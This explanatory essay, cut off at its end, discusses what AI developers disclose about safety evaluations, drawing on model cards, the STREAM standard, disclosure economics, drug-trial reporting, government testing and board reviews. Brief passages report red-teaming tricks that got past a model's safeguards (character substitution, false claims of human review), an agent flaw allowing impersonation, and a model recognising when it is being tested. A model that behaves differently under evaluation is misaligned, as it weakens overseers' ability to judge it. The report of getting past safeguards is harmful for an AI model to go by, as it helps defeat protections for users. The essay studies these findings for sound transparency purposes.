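# What AI developers should disclose about safety evaluations: existence, scope and results

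## What safety evaluations are and where they are reported

A safety evaluation tests what an AI model can do, or tends to do, to help judge whether it could cause harm. Most of the models tested are large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, which write text and code and increasingly carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves. Some evaluations test tendencies, such as whether the model deceives its users. Others, called dangerous-capability evaluations, measure abilities that could enable severe harm, such as helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks. A model may refuse to do something it is able to do, so a good result on refusals is weak evidence that it lacks the ability.

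Developers do most of this testing themselves. Anthropic, for example, ran most of the tests reported in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, and Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes similar arrangements at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Third-party evaluators, outside organisations that test the model or review the developer's tests, do some of the rest. Everyone else depends largely on what the developer chooses or is obliged to publish.

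### Kinds of evaluation

The simplest kind of safety evaluation is the question benchmark, a fixed set of questions with a fixed way of marking the answers. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that tests models, uses multiple-choice questions where the model must pick every correct answer, and open questions that graders mark against a rubric. A developer can ask each new model the same questions and compare the scores. The weakness is that answering questions about laboratory work is different from doing it.

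An agent task resembles the real activity more closely. The model gets a goal and tools and has to work through many steps. In two of Anthropic's virology tasks, for example, the model must design the whole process of acquiring a pathogen and is scored on all of it.

Red-teaming means attacking or probing a model to find out what harm it will help with. Testers often try to get past its defences with misleading instructions, role-play or repeated questioning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test of this kind that the model passes only if it withstands every attack in a series. This is a hard standard, because a model that resists 99 percent of attacks would withstand all of 100 independent ones only about 37 percent of the time. Red-teamers can also judge how useful a model would be to an attacker. Anthropic had experts rate this from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and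 a simple web search) to 4 (insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert). The biologists gave Mythos 5.1 a median rating of 2. These ratings are opinions, and experts can disagree. Of three chemists, two found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert and one gave it a 0.

A human uplift study is a controlled trial that measures how much the model adds to what people can already do. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed reporting standard (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), cites a definition that uses existing tools, such as internet search, as the baseline. Researchers often assign people at random to work with or without the model, so the difference between the groups shows the model's effect.

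Anthropic also ran an exercise in which five PhD-level biologists, each paired with a specialist in language models, planned a defence against an engineered crop disease. Seven of nine participants thought the task impossible without the model. But all five teams had the model, so the exercise had no comparison group and could not measure how much the model helped.

### One evaluation from start to finish

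A dangerous-capability evaluation starts from a threshold, the level of capability at which a developer's safety policy requires it to strengthen its safeguards or halt. For example, Anthropic's September 2026 test of virology knowledge in Mythos 5.1 relates to CB-1, the company's threshold for known chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain these weapons and use them with potentially catastrophic results.

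No company can test that directly, so Anthropic uses indirect tests. One is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a benchmark by SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety with questions about practical laboratory problems. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers another developer's model, notes that the VCT excludes explicitly hazardous material and measures relevant knowledge, not the ability to carry out an attack from end to end.

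A score on such a test means little without a baseline, which is the score that human experts, an earlier model or another comparison group got on the same test. Experts averaged 0.221 (about 22 percent) on the VCT, and Anthropic treats any model that reaches that average as notable.

Elicitation is the effort to draw out a model's full ability in a test, for example by prompting, tools or further training. A model that has learned to refuse dangerous questions can score badly on a test full of them because it refuses to answer. Anthropic saw this in its CB-1 tests, so it took several of the scores from an earlier version of the model that had not been trained to refuse. It had also updated the VCT to work with newer models' reasoning settings.

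Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58, more than two and a half times the expert average. Its predecessor, Mythos 5, scored 0.59, and another Anthropic model, Opus 5, scored 0.55. On the older version of the test software, Mythos 5 had scored 0.56 and Opus 5 had scored 0.59, so differences of a few points shouldn't be given much weight.

Anthropic weighed this score with others. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on the two long virology tasks, above the company's mark of 0.80. In a test of designing viral DNA that could evade commercial screening, it met all the criteria for only one of ten pathogens, though Anthropic doubts that this test predicts real success well. The company concluded that the model's capabilities "may cross the CB-1 threshold", and it treats the model as though they do.

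That conclusion involves safeguards, also called mitigations, which are measures that limit harmful use of a model, such as trained refusals and filters. For Mythos 5.1, they include filters that work during the conversation, controls on who may bypass them, and security against theft of the model. Anthropic released the same model as Fable, with strict safeguards for general use, and as Mythos, with looser safeguards for vetted users. It kept this arrangement for the next version in November, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

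Developers can report results under the same test name but measure different things. Beam's developer also reported a VCT result, but left out the questions with images, which by its count are 172 of 279. The expert baseline on the remaining questions is 21.1 percent. Beam's score is not directly comparable with Anthropic's because the two come from different sets of questions.

### From model cards to model reports

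Results like these appear in a model report, the document a developer publishes about a model and its tests, usually called a system card or a model card. The term "model card" goes back to *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, in which Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed that every released model come with a one- to two-page record of what it was for, what it was not for, and how well it worked for different groups of people. They were worried about models that make more errors for some groups than for others, such as face recognition that fails on darker-skinned women. Their two example cards described a smile detector and a toxic-comment detector.

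System cards extended reporting from single models to whole products, which may combine several models. By March 2024 many developers were publishing such documents voluntarily, but NTIA's *AI System Disclosures* (2024), from the US government's telecommunications agency, found that their contents varied widely. Meta gave a percentage breakdown of the training data for its LLaMA model but named no specific sources for LLaMA 2. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 withheld even the model's size. NTIA complained that such differences make it hard to tell whether a developer is hiding information or doesn't have it.

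The documents have since grown much longer. Anthropic's September card runs to more than 200 pages, with sections on cyberattacks, alignment (whether the model behaves as its developer intends) and the model's welfare. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from November, arranges its tests largely by the threshold they help assess, including separate groups for biological and chemical, cybersecurity and self-improvement capabilities.

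Mitchell and colleagues wanted model reports to help people choose a suitable model. Developers now also use them to support claims about how dangerous a model is and to explain why they released it. Developers may revise a report after publishing it. OpenAI corrected health-benchmark scores in the GPT-6 Astra card nineteen days after publication because it had misconfigured the original tests. Anyone who cites a figure from a model report should therefore note the date of the version.

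Risk reports and safety cases are two other kinds of document related to the model report. A risk report sets out the evidence for and against a model being dangerous and estimates the remaining risk. Anthropic publishes risk reports on a separate schedule, and each one covers all of its current models. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

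### Who reads them, and what they have to decide

Mitchell and colleagues listed seven kinds of reader, from software developers to people whom a model's decisions affect. The results also matter to investors, whom they did not list, because a product can be restricted or stopped if an evaluation finds it dangerous.

| Reader | Decision |
|---|---|
| Customers | Whether to buy the model, for which jobs, and what protections to add themselves |
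| Regulators | Whether the developer has met its duties, and whether to investigate or intervene |
| Investors | Whether to fund the developer, and at what price, given the chance of a delayed product or a lawsuit |
| Outside researchers | Whether the evidence supports the developer's conclusion, and what to test next |
| Rival developers | Whether their own models need similar tests and safeguards |
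| The public | Whether to use the model, and whether to press for stricter rules or seek a remedy for harm |

Readers of evaluation reports want different amounts of detail. A company choosing a supplier may need a page or two. NIST, the US standards institute, includes such buyers among the readers of these reports in its draft guidance on benchmarks. A researcher may need the full method. For this reason, NTIA recommended publishing at several levels of detail, and noted that some information might go only to governments.

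Detail also lets readers reach conclusions that the developer did not draw. OpenAI reported that its GPT-6.2 models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, and that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, used such findings to argue that similar scores meant OpenAI was losing ground, because the tests were becoming more misleading. Readers may disagree, but without the finding about test recognition they would have had much less basis for debating the argument.

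### Three levels of disclosure

Suppose a developer has tested an invented system, Model K, for its ability to break into computer networks. An existence disclosure states that the developer ran an evaluation, without its scope or results:

> Before releasing Model K, we tested whether it could carry out cyberattacks.

A scope disclosure gives an account of what the developer tested, on which version of the model, how, by whom and under what limits:

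> We tested whether a version of Model K without trained refusals could break into 40 simulated company networks with standard hacking tools and no human help. It had ten attempts at each network and eight hours per attempt. Our security staff ran the test over two weeks in March, and no outside party checked it.

A results disclosure gives the findings, with the uncertainty and comparisons that a reader needs to interpret them:

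> Model K broke into an average of 6 of the 40 networks per attempt (95% confidence interval: 4 to 8). Our previous model averaged 3, and professional security testers with the same tools and time averaged 22.

A developer can report a score without explaining how it was obtained, which makes the score look more informative than it is. McCaslin and colleagues point to model reports that place a model "above human average" without clearly defining how expert those humans were. Outperforming the average member of the public would support a very different conclusion from outperforming the average working virologist.

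### STREAM, a checklist for model reports

In STREAM (a Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports), McCaslin and colleagues propose what information about tests a model report should include. The first version covers question benchmarks and similar tests of chemical and biological capabilities. Of the eight authors, two work at SecureBio, two at METR (a research organisation that tests AI models), two at the research institute GovAI and one at Stanford; the first author is independent. SecureBio helped to build the VCT and METR tested Mythos 5.1, so several authors belong to organisations whose work appears in the reports they want to improve, which gives them both inside knowledge and an interest in the outcome.

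The three lead authors drafted separate versions from an earlier checklist, merged them, and revised the result after comments from 23 outside experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. They ended up with 28 criteria in six groups:

- threat relevance (three criteria): which danger the test bears on;
- test construction, grading and scoring (nine): what the test consists of and who or what marks it;
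- model elicitation (three): which version the developer tested, and how hard it tried;
- model performance (three): the scores and their uncertainty;
- baseline performance (five): what the scores stand against;
- results interpretation (five): what the developer concludes, and what would have changed its mind.

Some criteria are alternatives because a test graded by people requires different details from one graded by a computer. The information has to be in the model report itself, so a developer gets no credit for a human baseline that appears only in the benchmark's original paper.

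McCaslin and colleagues make an exception for information hazards, meaning true information that could help someone cause harm if published. A developer may withhold such details without losing credit if it shows them to an independent body and the report includes that body's attestation, a signed statement in which the body confirms that it has seen the details and reports what it found.

Other researchers have since continued this work. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares published reports with STREAM, and *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a broader template that both people and software can read.

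STREAM measures how well a developer reports a test, not how good the test is. A developer could write ten very easy questions, describe them perfectly and score highly, because readers would have enough information to see that the test was poor. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge this and warn against using the standard directly to judge whether a model is safe.

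## What a reader learns from a statement that tests were run

Suppose Model K's developer says only that it tested the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. A reader learns almost nothing from this about whether Model K is dangerous, and only a little about the developer. Whether the reader can infer more depends on what the developer would have published if the test had gone badly, and on how many other tests it ran.

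### A worked example

Imagine that one in five models of a certain kind is dangerous, meaning that it has an ability that could enable severe harm. A developer has a test that flags 80 percent of dangerous models and clears 90 percent of safe ones. A positive result means that the test indicates danger. Out of 1,000 such models, the average outcome would be:

| | Negative result | Positive result | Total |
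|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | 40 | 160 | 200 |
| Safe models | 720 | 80 | 800 |
| All models | 760 | 240 | 1,000 |

Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, amounts here to dividing one number in a column by another. If the developer reports a negative result, the model is one of 760, of which 40 are dangerous, so the probability of danger falls from 20 percent to about 5 percent. If the developer reports a positive result, the probability rises to 160 in 240, or about 67 percent. (A developer that makes little effort at elicitation will miss more of the dangerous models, which makes its negative results less reassuring.)

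Suppose the developer says only "we tested it". If every developer tests its models and releases them whatever the result, all 1,000 models come with that statement, and 200 of them are dangerous. The reader's estimate of the chance that a given model is dangerous therefore stays at 20 percent. Even a perfect test would not change that estimate until somebody published the result.

People often take "tested" to mean "passed", which would be reasonable if developers never released a model that tested positive. Every released model would then be one of the 760 that tested negative, and the probability that it was dangerous would be 5 percent, even if no one published a score. If only half of developers held back models that tested positive, that probability would be about 14 percent (120 dangerous models among 880 released). A reader therefore needs to know the developer's rule for releasing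 models before taking reassurance from a release, and real rules are more complicated than these. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 while treating it as over the CB-1 threshold, so the release was not evidence that the model lacked the ability that threshold covers.

A reader may still learn something about the developer from the statement. Suppose half of developers are careful, and 90 percent of careful developers test their models, compared with 60 percent of careless ones. Out of 100 developers, 45 careful and 30 careless ones can truthfully say they tested. The statement should therefore raise a reader's belief that the developer is careful from 50 percent to 60 percent (45 out of 75). A statement that a company's board has reviewed its controls is similarly weak evidence, since careless companies can make it too.

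This small gain in confidence hardly changes the estimated chance that a model is dangerous. If 15 percent of careful developers' models are dangerous and 25 percent of careless developers' models are, the estimate falls from 20 percent to 19 percent. A reader would learn more from the absence of a statement. If every developer that runs tests says so, the silent ones are five careful and 20 careless developers, so a reader's belief that a silent developer is careful should drop from 50 percent to 20 percent.

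### When silence is bad news

Economists have studied a similar problem, in which a seller knows more about a product than the buyer and chooses how much to reveal. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller with boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many apples are in each box and may stay silent, but may not lie. A buyer who sees an unlabelled box should assume it is empty, because a seller with three apples in the box would have gained by announcing "at least three". By the same reasoning, the buyer should take a label that promises at least six apples to mean exactly six, since a seller with seven would have promised seven. The seller can foresee this, and so does best by giving the true number.

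In what economists call unraveling, the AI developer with the best safety results would publish them to distinguish itself from the rest. Readers would then think less of the developers that were still silent, so the one with the next-best results would gain by publishing too. This would continue until only the developer with the worst results had nothing to gain by publishing, and readers could infer from its silence that its results were the worst.

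Milgrom (1981) proved a more general version in *Good News and Bad News*. In his model, a salesman has several pieces of data about a product and can conceal any of them but cannot misreport them. The buyer assumes that anything the salesman conceals is unfavourable, so the salesman's best strategy is to disclose everything that matters.

If AI developers were in this position, nobody would need to force them to publish results. Grossman asked what a disclosure law would add to a law against lying, and in his basic model it adds very little. But the argument depends on conditions that AI evaluations often don't meet.

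One condition is that the buyer can check the claim. A buyer can count apples or weigh a diamond. Grossman contrasted this with a doctor's claim that "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world", which a patient cannot check, partly because nobody has defined "best". "We tested the model extensively" is hard to check for the same reason, since nobody has defined "extensively". Milgrom's condition is stricter. His buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know" and so can detect any concealment. An outsider who reads a model report cannot verify that statement.

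Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without changing the firm's future earnings. One explanation is that investors do not know whether the manager has a forecast. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) describes this setting as one where people with evidence can pretend to have none, and people without evidence cannot prove that they have none. Unraveling then fails because the silent include people with nothing to report as well as people with bad news. Lecture slides from Duke University (2025) describe this as a "benefit of doubt" that lets some informed managers withhold what they know.

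Developers can enjoy the same benefit. Suppose now that only half of them test their models, and that those who do so publish negative results and keep quiet about positive ones. Of 1,000 models, 500 go untested, and 100 of these are dangerous. Developers test the other 500 and get 120 positive results, 80 of them for dangerous models. A reader who hears nothing about a model knows only that it belongs to one of these two groups. Together they contain 620 models, of which 180 are dangerous, so silence means a probability of about 29 percent. That is worse than the 20 percent the reader started with, but much better than a developer with a positive result deserves. The more developers test, the less cover the others give it:

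| Share of developers that test | Probability that a model is dangerous if its developer is silent |
|---|---|
| 10% | 21% |
| 50% | 29% |
| 90% | 52% |
| 100% | 67% |

Once readers know that a particular developer ran the test without publishing the result, they can infer that its model must be one of the 120 that tested positive. The probability that the model is dangerous is then 67 percent, the same as if the developer had published the result.

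Under these rules, a developer that says "we tested it" without giving a result raises the probability from 29 percent to 67 percent, and would have done better to say nothing. Real developers still make such statements, either because they have reasons for withholding results that are unrelated to whether the results are good, or because they expect most readers not to reason this way.

A developer can also avoid bad news by not looking for it. *Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) is part of a growing body of economic research in which the informed party first decides what to find out and then what to disclose. If readers punish a developer that is known to have run a test but hasn't published the result, and give the benefit of the doubt to one that may not have tested, the developer has a reason to skip the test. Readers who want results therefore also need a way to tell whether a developer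 has looked for the most serious dangers.

### Why the whole list of tests matters

Developers usually run many tests and can choose which results to publish. In Milgrom's version of this problem, the buyer can absorb only a limited number of facts. If the salesman has ten facts and the buyer can absorb three, the salesman reports the three most favourable. The buyer is not fooled, because he knows there are ten and assumes that the other seven are no better than the worst of the three. A reader of a model report, however, may not know how many results the developer had to choose from.

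To see how much difference this makes, suppose that the developer runs five independent tests, each as accurate as the one in the worked example, and publishes a single negative result if it gets one. A safe model will almost certainly produce at least one negative. A dangerous model produces a negative 20 percent of the time on each test, so the chance of at least one in five is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 percent. The probability that the model is dangerous is then:

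(0.2 × 0.67) / (0.2 × 0.67 + 0.8 × 1.00) ≈ 14%

A reader who assumed that the published result was the only one would put the probability that the model is dangerous at 5 percent. But if the developer could choose from 20 tests, even a dangerous model would produce at least one negative result 99 percent of the time, so the published result would barely move the reader from the original 20 percent.

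The probability that the model is dangerous depends on the results of all five tests. It is over 99 percent if four were positive, about 15 percent if two were, and about one in 7,000 if none were. The developer could publish the same single negative result in each case.

In practice, tests of the same model are rarely independent. A model that has learned to refuse dangerous questions may do badly on all five tests for that reason alone, so five negatives justify much less confidence than this calculation suggests. The same overlap makes it harder to cherry-pick a misleading result. If all five tests always gave the same answer, there would be no differing results to choose from, and one published negative would again mean 5 percent.

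It is also hard to say what counts as one test. A developer can repeat an evaluation with new prompts, more attempts or different software, often quickly and cheaply, and the score may change each time, as Opus 5's did when Anthropic updated its virology test. A list that only names the tests would let a developer choose the best of several runs, so the list should also include repeated runs and changes of settings.

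### What clinical trials show about selective reporting

Drug trials show how large the effect of selective reporting can be, because the US regulator has a list of trials to check the published record against. A company must register with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) every trial it intends to use to support an application to sell a drug. The trial plan fixes in advance how the company will collect and analyse the data. The company must later report the results obtained by those methods and hand over the raw data.

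Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, compared the FDA's files on 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients, with the medical journals. They searched databases and wrote to the manufacturers to find the matching articles. In medical research, a positive trial is one in which the drug works, which is good news for the company, whereas a positive test for danger is bad news for an AI developer.

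| FDA's judgement of the trial | Trials | Published in line with the FDA's judgement | Published as positive, against the FDA's judgement | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | n/a | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

A doctor who read all the articles would have found 51 trials, 48 of them (94 percent) apparently successful, but the FDA judged only 51 percent of all the trials successful. The FDA did not count 11 of the 48 as successes. Each of those 11 had failed on the outcome it was designed to measure, and its article presented some other, favourable result as the main one. Nine of the 11 articles left out the failure. The articles also made the drugs look stronger than they were, with an average advantage over placebo of 0.41 standard deviations, compared with 0.31 in the FDA's data.

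Turner and colleagues could not tell how often companies had failed to submit the missing trials and how often journals had rejected them. Either way, a doctor choosing a drug would not find those trials in the journals. An AI developer cannot blame journals for leaving out an evaluation, because it publishes its own model reports.

Publishing a trial does not always disclose its result. *Hiding negative trials by pooling them* re-examined the same 74 trials and found that many of those without their own article had appeared in articles that combined several trials. Only nine had not appeared anywhere. But only 5 percent of the combined articles reached a negative conclusion, all of them about safety, and most did not report whether the drug had beaten placebo in the individual trials. An AI developer could similarly hide a bad result by publishing only an average over many safety tests.

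Even when a negative trial is published on its own, its summary can mislead. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* covers the 74 trials and 31 later ones. The FDA considered 52 of these 105 trials negative or questionable. Only 15 of the 52 were published as negative, and five of those 15 had abstracts concluding that the treatment worked.

Public registration was the main remedy. A registry records that a trial exists and what it will measure before anyone knows the result. The US registry ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, but few researchers used it at first. In 2004, a group of leading medical journals announced that they would publish only trials that researchers had registered in advance, and registrations rose by 73 percent over five months the following year. A 2007 US law made registration compulsory for many trials and added a public database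 of basic results.

Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in a follow-up with the same main title, checked whether reporting had improved by examining 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. Journals had accurately published all 15 positive trials and seven of the 15 negative ones (47 percent). For the older drugs, they had accurately published 11 percent of the negative trials (four of 37; the 2008 count was three of 36). The researchers think registration played a major part in the change, but note that lawsuits and bad publicity might have brought about much of it without registration. With only four drugs, one company's habits can change the totals a great deal.

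Most trials of vilazodone, one of the four, still went unpublished. The FDA's files contained seven trials, two positive and five negative, and journals published only the two positive ones. A doctor who relied on the journals would have seen a drug that succeeded every time.

Registration has worked less well than it could have because the US government has not enforced the law. By 2022, over $5 billion in possible fines had gone uncollected. Journals that claimed to require registration also kept publishing unregistered trials. Turner and colleagues favour a further step, Registered Reports, in which a journal decides whether to publish a study before the researchers do it. An AI developer could do much the same by naming its tests in advance and promising to publish the results, whatever they are.

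### The case for publishing only that a test took place

A developer may have good reasons to announce a test and withhold everything else. The most serious is that the details of a biological test, or of a successful attack on a model's safeguards, may be information hazards. A careful report also takes weeks, while a developer can publish one sentence on the day of release, and rushing the report increases the risk of errors like those OpenAI had to correct in its GPT-6 Astra card. Even a bare statement puts the test on record, so customers, journalists and legislators know what to ask for.

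A result is usually much less sensitive than the method that produced it, so the argument for keeping results secret is weaker than it looks. For example, Anthropic published Mythos 5.1's score on the virology test without giving anyone a usable recipe. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026), a theoretical paper, finds that in its model a disclosure cost excuses silence only if it outweighs what the discloser would gain by revealing the information. A developer that withholds something on grounds of secrecy should therefore be able to explain what harm it could do and why a less detailed version cannot be published.

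Secrecy also protects a developer from suspicion only if it applies to good and bad results alike. Suppose every developer runs tests, but half never publish results and the other half publish only negative ones. If a developer then says only "we tested it", the probability of danger is about 29 percent, by the same arithmetic as before. If 90 percent of developers never published results, it would be about 21 percent, and the statement would barely change a reader's estimate. But if developers keep a result secret because it is alarming, secrecy is a sign of danger. Some will do this in good faith, since announcing that a model can help build weapons might attract people who want to build them. A reader should be particularly suspicious when a report gives dozens of results but leaves one out.

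The need to move quickly is a good reason to delay publishing test results, but not to withhold them permanently. A developer that has not finished its analysis can say when it will publish the results. If it publishes nothing by that date, readers will know it missed its own deadline.

The argument from the record is the strongest, but it works best for a statement made before the test. A developer that announces a test beforehand can no longer wait for the result before deciding whether to mention the test at all. If it later says nothing, readers in the worked example can raise their estimate from 29 percent to 67 percent. The record also has to be specific enough for someone to follow up. A journalist could ask in July about the statement "We tested Model K for cyberattack capabilities in March and will publish the results by June," but "We take safety testing seriously" gives them nothing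 specific to check.

All of this assumes a sceptical reader. Many people who read that a company tested its model will assume the model passed, and will feel safer than the statement justifies.

### What the US government's tests tell the public

The US government tests American models before release through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards institute NIST. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, a newsletter article from spring 2026, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to take part and that Google, Microsoft and xAI had now joined them. The companies would supply versions of their models with few or no safeguards, and the tests would concentrate on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The government did not disclose the details of the agreements, and the group responsible for the tests had not said which benchmarks it would use.

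The companies' own statements, collected in Rozen and Godoy's Reuters article *What we know about US stress tests of Google, xAI and Microsoft*, added little. Based on a post by OpenAI's head of global affairs, the article reports that "OpenAI is working with the group to test GPT-5.5-Cyber". This identifies the model and the tester, but not what the tests measured or found. A Google DeepMind spokesperson said the company would provide access to its "proprietary models" and data. Microsoft said it would work with the government "to build shared datasets and workflows to assess advanced AI models", in Reuters' paraphrase, but did not specify which models. The Google and Microsoft statements are weaker than existence disclosures because they promise future cooperation and do not report that any test has taken place.

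Anthropic and OpenAI did publish findings from earlier work with CAISI. Anthropic said testers had got past its safeguards with tricks such as substituting characters or claiming that a human had already reviewed the request, and that it had since fixed these weaknesses. OpenAI described a flaw in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that operates a computer for its user. An attacker could have taken remote control of the systems the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where they had logged in.

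These findings are useful because they show that the tests were serious enough to find real faults, and neither company had to publish them. But a fault is easier to disclose once it has been repaired, and the companies chose which faults to describe. Readers of the Reuters account cannot tell how many attacks the testers tried, how many succeeded, or whether any faults remained at release.

A reader could learn something from a model's release if the government blocked the release of dangerous models. But when the programme expanded, participation was voluntary, and the administration had not said what controls it would impose after a bad result. Government testers may well be stricter than a company's own staff, but the public learns nothing from a stricter test if the result stays private and the model is released either way.

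CAISI can report in much more detail. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is a 21-page report on a Chinese developer's open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Z.ai released the model on June 16. The report is dated July 8 but includes a stock-market figure from July 17, so the published version must be slightly later. CAISI still needed only about a month, which suggests that the need for speed justifies at most a short delay in reporting the details.

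The report states the exact model version CAISI ran, the computing budget for most tests that required the model to act over many steps, and which safeguards were active. CAISI also reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that it had set the model up correctly. The report gives error margins and comparison scores for other models. It also identifies all 15 benchmarks behind its overall rating, listing nine with scores in a table and naming six older ones.

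This detail lets readers compare the developer's claims with independent results. Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2 was roughly between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in capability. On a software test that CAISI wrote and kept private, so that no model could have seen the answers in training, GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6. Z.ai had published no results for cyberattack ability or safeguards. CAISI found that the model refused most openly malicious requests for help with cyberattacks, but never refused in ten longer tasks that required working attack code and had no obviously malicious purpose.

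Outsiders cannot rerun the private tests in CAISI's report. CAISI does not say how many biological questions it asked, and it measured only whether the model answered them and in how much detail. A reader learns that GLM-5.2 answers more sensitive biological questions than the American models, but not whether its answers are correct or would help anyone make a weapon.

Several things may explain why the public learned so much more about GLM-5.2 than about the pre-release tests of American models. CAISI could download GLM-5.2 from a public website, but it depends on American companies' cooperation for access to their unreleased models, and it may have promised them confidentiality. Outsiders cannot check because the government did not disclose the agreements. The US government also has an interest in showing that Chinese models are behind, which is what the GLM-5.2 report concludes. That interest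 is a reason to ask whether CAISI would publish an equally detailed report that embarrassed an American company, though it does not make the scores wrong.

CAISI has in fact published some results for American models, as comparisons in the GLM-5.2 report. One test, ExploitBench, measures how far a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack:

| Model | Developer | ExploitBench score |
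|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 57.2% ± 1.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 40.7% ± 1.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 38.1% ± 1.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | 21.4% ± 0.9 |

CAISI ran these tests on versions of the American models without the external filters that the public versions have, though the models could still refuse requests on their own. The scores are therefore a better guide to what the models can do than to what an ordinary user could get from them. CAISI does not give the dates of the runs, so a reader cannot tell whether any of the scores come from tests before release.

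## How companies report on reviews of their boards, controls and accounts

Companies decided how much to publish about reviews of themselves long before AI safety evaluations existed. Boards assess their own work, directors check the controls meant to prevent fraud and error, and auditors examine the accounts. Shareholders see almost none of this directly, so they depend on what the company publishes, much as readers of a model report depend on the developer. Regulators have tried for years to make these reports more informative, and researchers have measured whether investors learn anything new from fuller ones.

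### Board evaluations

A board evaluation is a review of how well a company's directors do their job. Most boards evaluate themselves, usually once a year. The Council of Institutional Investors (CII), an American association of pension funds and other large shareholders, asked its members which companies described these reviews best. CII's *Best Disclosure* (2014) reports their answers, which fall into the same three levels as disclosures about AI tests.

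Most major US companies had a board review in place, but their proxy materials, which shareholders receive before voting on directors, often disclosed only that the review existed. This does not help shareholders decide whether to re-elect a director, because a board that spent ten minutes on a questionnaire could make the same disclosure as one that spent a month on interviews.

Companies with better disclosures explained who evaluates whom, how often, who sees the results and how the board decides what to do about them. PotashCorp, a Canadian fertiliser company, used a table with separate entries for the full board, its committees, their chairs and individual directors. General Electric gave a short overview in its proxy statement and linked to a longer document, which listed the areas where directors were asked to suggest improvements. Neither company discussed what its latest review had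 found.

The third group also reported findings and a plan. The mining company BHP Billiton devoted about half of its account to that year's assessments and the improvements its board had agreed. Dunelm, a British retailer, reported separately on what it had done about the 2012 findings, what it found in 2013 and what it would do next. It also named the outside firm that ran the review and said the firm had no conflict of interest. Readers could use the following year's report to check whether Dunelm had done what it planned.

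CII describes the mechanics approach as "evergreen" because a company can reprint the same text every year if its process does not change. A developer's scope disclosure has to describe the tests of the particular model, so copying this approach would leave out too much. For example, the statement "Before each release, our safety team runs a set of cyberattack tests and reports to senior management" could remain true even if the team had three days to test Model K and six weeks to test the model before it.

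CII's informal survey shows what some attentive investors like to read, but not that companies with better disclosures have better boards.

By 2018, bare statements had become rare among the largest US companies. Davis and Whitehill, in *Board Evaluation Disclosure*, a later CII study, cite a finding by the accounting firm EY that 93 percent of the Fortune 100 companies that filed proxy statements that year gave at least some substantive information about their reviews. Davis and Whitehill looked at the proxy statements of more than 100 prominent companies and drew up seven signs of a strong process:

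| Element | What a good disclosure covers |
|---|---|
| Three levels of review | How the company assesses the board, its committees and individual directors |
| Peer review | Whether the board considered having directors assess each other anonymously |
| Timing and format | How often reviews happen, and why the board chose questionnaires, interviews or discussions |
| Follow-through | Specific changes the board made because of earlier reviews |
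| Succession planning | How the results affect who stays on the board and who joins it |
| Independent leadership | What part the independent chair or lead independent director plays |
| Third parties and technology | Whether the board considered outside help, and what it would add |

Follow-through is the most useful of these for a model report because it connects a finding to an action that outsiders may be able to check. Regions Financial, a US bank, wrote that its 2017 reviews had led the board to start regular joint meetings of its risk and audit committees, among other changes. A developer could similarly state which weakness a test found, what the company changed and whether the weakness remained when it repeated the test.

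### What the UK Code asks for

The British system is more demanding. Listed companies must either follow the provisions of the UK Corporate Governance Code, which the Financial Reporting Council (FRC) maintains, or explain why they have not. White & Case's *Comparison of 2018 UK Corporate Governance Code and 2024 UK Corporate Governance Code* (2024) gives the text. The board should review its performance every year, and in the 350 largest listed companies an outsider should run the review at least once every three years. The annual report should name the outside reviewer and state any other connection the reviewer has with the company or its directors. It should also describe how the review was done, how much contact the reviewer had with the board, the outcomes, the actions taken and the effect on the board's future membership.

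A company that departs from a provision must explain why, and the FRC's *Annual Review of Corporate Governance Reporting* (2025) shows how much these explanations vary in quality. Its weak example paraphrases a company that had skipped the outside review and said only that an anonymous internal questionnaire was enough to produce honest feedback. The FRC would have liked the company to give the date of the last outside review, the reason for not having one this year, what the board did instead, whether it plans one in future and some of the findings. An AI developer that skipped a test it normally runs could disclose almost the same information.

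The Code's newest requirement concerns controls, the checks a company uses to keep its operations and accounts in order. Provision 29 applies to financial years that begin on or after 1 January 2026, so the first reports under it will appear in 2027. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Corporate Reporting* (2026), the board must include:

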